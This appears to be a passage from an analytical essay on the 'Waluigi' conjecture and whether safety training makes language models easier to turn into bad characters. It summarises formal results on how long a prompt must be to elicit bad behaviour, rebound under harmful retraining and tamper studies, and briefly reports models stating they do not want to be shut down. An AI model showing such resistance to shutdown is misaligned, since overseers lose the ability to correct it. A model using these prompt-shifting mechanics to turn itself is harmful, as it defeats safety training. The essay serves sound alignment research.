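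Others defended the conjecture by arguing that models have limited memory. If a model could consider only the last ten letters, Waluigi's weight would never fall below 1 in 1,025. Each letter would then have about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B, and a B would probably appear within about 1,400 letters. But this result depends heavily on the length of the memory. With a memory of 100 letters, Waluigi's weight would fall below 1 in 10³⁰.

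Nardo replied that training would leave only bad characters that hide well. A Waluigi that wrote B once in 1,000 letters would be much harder to rule out, since 100 As in a row would change the odds by only about 10 percent. It would also misbehave much less often. Nardo conceded that a model won't inevitably switch to the bad character, partly because it can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. Another reader noted that fiction has plenty of gruff characters who turn out to be kind, so a rude reply needn't permanently rule out a good character.

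The sharpest disagreement was about RLHF. Nardo argued that it can't remove a bad character that behaves well whenever labellers are judging it, and that it may even make chatbots worse. A critic asked how training could strengthen such a character. If the good and bad characters give identical replies during training, the reward raises both by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (factor for bad character / factor for good character) = old odds × 1

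The bad character remains, but it is no stronger relative to the good one than before. Nardo pointed to research by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which some worrying statements, such as that the model did not want to be shut down, became more common with more RLHF. That is evidence that RLHF can have unwanted effects, but those statements are neither abuse nor the opposite of what the labellers rewarded.

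Another reader thought Bing might simply have had poor fine-tuning, and cited ChatGPT as a model that fine-tuning had made harder to manipulate. The post's evidence can't settle the question because it includes no comparison of a trained chatbot with the same model before training.

### A formal Waluigi

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) turned the idea into a theorem in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a model as several characters whose probabilities are multiplied together, each raised to the power of its weight:

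P(reply) ∝ P₁(reply)^*a*₁ · P₂(reply)^*a*₂ · … · Pₙ(reply)^*a*ₙ

The weights *a* add up to 1. According to the theorem, if the good character's weight rises but the model's overall behaviour has to stay close to what it was, the weight of at least one opposing character must also rise to offset the change.

Suppose there are three characters, one good, one neutral and one exactly opposed to the good one. If the good character's weight rises by 0.10, the model's behaviour would normally shift by 0.10 in the good direction. If the limit on change allows a shift of only 0.04, the opposed character's weight has to rise by at least 0.06 and the neutral character's has to fall by at least 0.16.

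But if the limit is 0.10 or more, the opposed character's weight needn't rise, so the result holds only when the limit is tight enough to cancel part of the improvement. RLHF's drift penalty discourages change, but developers use safety training to change how a model behaves, and the change is large on the prompts that matter most. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the opposed character becomes easier to bring out. Lee, Kondor and Ngo caution that their analysis is a theoretical baseline and doesn't identify such characters inside any particular model.

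### Treating a model as a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result about prompts in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P(text) = *p* · P₋(text) + (1 − *p*) · P₊(text)

Here *p* is the weight of the bad part before anyone has written a prompt. The proof rests on these assumptions:

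- every sentence has a true behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good);
- whatever the prompt, the bad part's average score is no higher than some negative number *γ*;
- in text that the bad part would write, each new sentence is on average likelier under the bad part than under the good part, and the logarithm of that ratio averages more than some positive number *D*, however long the text already is.

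If these hold and *p* is above zero, there is always a prompt that brings the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, where *ε* is as small as one likes. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/*D*) · (log(1/*p*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

The proof works like the earlier calculation about helpful and malicious characters, except that the evidence comes from the prompt instead of from training examples. Each sentence multiplies the odds on the bad part by about exp(*D*). If the bad part starts with a weight of 0.1 percent and each sentence is *e* (about 2.7) times likelier under it, *D* is 1 and the weights change as follows:

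| Sentences in the prompt | Odds on the bad part | Weight of the bad part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| 5 | 1 to 6.7 | 13% |
| 6 | 1 to 2.5 | 29% |
| 7 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 22 to 1 | 96% |

The odds pass 50-50 after seven sentences. The theorem's formula, with *ε* at 0.1, gives 11 sentences. Cutting the bad part's initial weight by a factor of 100, to 0.001 percent, would add only about five sentences, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the weight.

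The theorem also has some reassuring consequences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the prompt needed to overcome it. In a conversation, each well-behaved reply counts as evidence for the good part, so the user has to supply more text in total. Picking the best of several replies also helps, but only a little. With *D* at 1, picking the best of 100 adds about 4.6 sentences to the guaranteed length.

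### Where real chatbots may differ

The most doubtful assumption is that the bad part never recovers. Qi and colleagues trained a Llama chat model to break off a harmful answer and refuse, which greatly reduced how often it continued a harmful opening. The theorem wouldn't apply to a model that recovered reliably from any amount of bad text, because no part of that model would stay bad whatever the prompt. No known chatbot is that reliable, but developers do train their models on hostile conversations.

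The mixture also treats all the text in a conversation as evidence about who is writing. But a chatbot learns to distinguish the user's messages from its own replies, so an abusive message from the user needn't count as evidence that the assistant is abusive. If chatbots make this distinction well, each hostile sentence from the user should shift the odds less than the mixture implies.

The theorem also covers only the model, so in practice a filter could still block the reply. It guarantees that the next sentence will be bad, but not that a long abusive answer will follow.

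Wolf and colleagues checked the theory on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They could not extract a bad part from the model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to express the opposite attitude. Long enough prompts turned the chat model after a few sentences, roughly as their estimates implied. Its default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Even after it turned, the model produced a mixture of bad replies and replies that tried to avoid bad behaviour.

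*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) describes a similar possibility, that fine-tuning changes only how much weight a model gives to different tasks, not its knowledge of them. Consistent with this, examples in a prompt can bring back behaviour that fine-tuning had suppressed. But neither means that the trained model is easier to turn than the original.

### When training could shorten the path

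In the mixture, the number of sentences needed to reach even odds is:

log((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *D*

Safety training lowers *p*, which lengthens the path. If it also makes bad behaviour more distinct from good behaviour, *D* rises and the path gets shorter. Training makes the model easier to turn only if *D* rises by a larger factor than the logarithm does. The numbers in this table are invented, apart from the fivefold rise in *D*:

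| Model | Weight of the bad part | *D* | Sentences to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 10% | 0.2 | 11 |
| Trained, with *D* unchanged | 0.1% | 0.2 | 35 |
| Trained, with *D* five times higher | 0.1% | 1 | 7 |
| Trained harder, with *D* five times higher | 0.001% | 1 | 12 |

In experiments on Llama 2, Wolf and colleagues estimated that *D* was about five times higher in the chat model than in the base model for two kinds of attitude, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They suggest that RLHF may make bad behaviour both rarer and more distinct, but leave this as an open conjecture.

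This is the best quantitative support for the alignment paradox, and West and Aydin cite the paper as evidence for it. But Wolf and colleagues also found that the base model took little effort to provoke, so its lower *D* didn't make it hard to turn. They also draw a more hopeful conclusion from the theorem, that a model that is better aligned initially takes a longer prompt to turn. The two conclusions are compatible because the second applies when *D* is fixed.

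### Rebound after retraining

The mixture result is about prompts, but Ji and colleagues make a comparable claim about further training. They claim that the more deeply a model is aligned, the faster it returns to its pre-training behaviour when someone trains it in the opposite direction, an effect they call rebound. According to the summary of their experiments in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models that had seen more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster when trained on bad ones.

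A model whose safety score falls faster isn't necessarily easier to turn. Suppose a base model scores 50 for safety, a lightly trained version 70 and a thoroughly trained version 90, and each round of harmful retraining halves the gap between a trained version's score and the base model's. After one round the two trained versions score 60 and 70, and after two rounds 55 and 60. The thoroughly trained model loses twice as many points each round but is still safer. To show that better safety training makes a model easier to turn, a study would have to find that the thoroughly trained model scores lower than the lightly trained one after the same retraining.

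*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a slightly different result. The researchers trained base models to follow instructions, trained them in one direction for varying numbers of steps, and then reversed the direction. All the models quickly returned to their starting level, however long they had been trained in the first direction. Longer training gave little extra protection against reversal, but the result doesn't show that it made the models worse than they would have been without it.

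Rebound also removes alignment rather than inverting it. Ji and colleagues call what they study "inverse alignment," but they define the term as returning a model to roughly how it behaved before alignment.

### Trained and untrained models compared

The most direct test is to tamper with a safety-trained model and one without safety training in the same way. OpenAI came close to this by comparing safety-trained models with its helpful-only models, which had no safety training. The safety-trained model did not end up clearly more misaligned in either experiment.

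TamperBench gave mixed results. Some chat models scored as more harmful than their base models, but probably because they wrote better answers. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the best-aligned models deteriorated most. This is more consistent with the idea that better safety training makes a model easier to turn, but the models that deteriorated most didn't necessarily end up worse than the others.

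InstructGPT is the one clear case in which training made a model easier to turn. When told to be biased, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3, probably because it followed instructions better, not because it was better at telling right from wrong. Researchers who compare chatbots with base models need to separate these effects, because a base model may fail to produce abuse on request simply because it misunderstands the request.

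A fair test would compare versions of one model that differ only in their safety training. It would measure how much prompting, steering or retraining each version needs to reach the same rate of toxic replies, and people would read the replies. None of these studies does all of that for toxic language.

### Clear separation also helps defenders

The separation that worries West and Aydin also helps make models safer. Orgad and colleagues could prune the weights behind harmful replies with less damage in chat models than in most base models, because those weights were easier to separate. In Sam and colleagues' experiments, the models that had learned from the beginning to tag harmful text were the easiest to steer towards safe replies. The steering software generated several drafts at once and dropped those in which the model was likely to produce the warning tag next.

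Lee, Kondor and Ngo also proved a result that favours defenders. In their framework, bringing out the bad character and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than the same small change to the model would if it only strengthened the good character. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that a model trained partly on 4chan became less toxic after treatment than one trained only on clean text. However, the theorem isn't about pre-training data, and neither result covers later tampering.

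Access to the model determines who gains more from clear separation. Only the developer can directly use that separation in a hosted chatbot, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it to make the output less toxic or more toxic.
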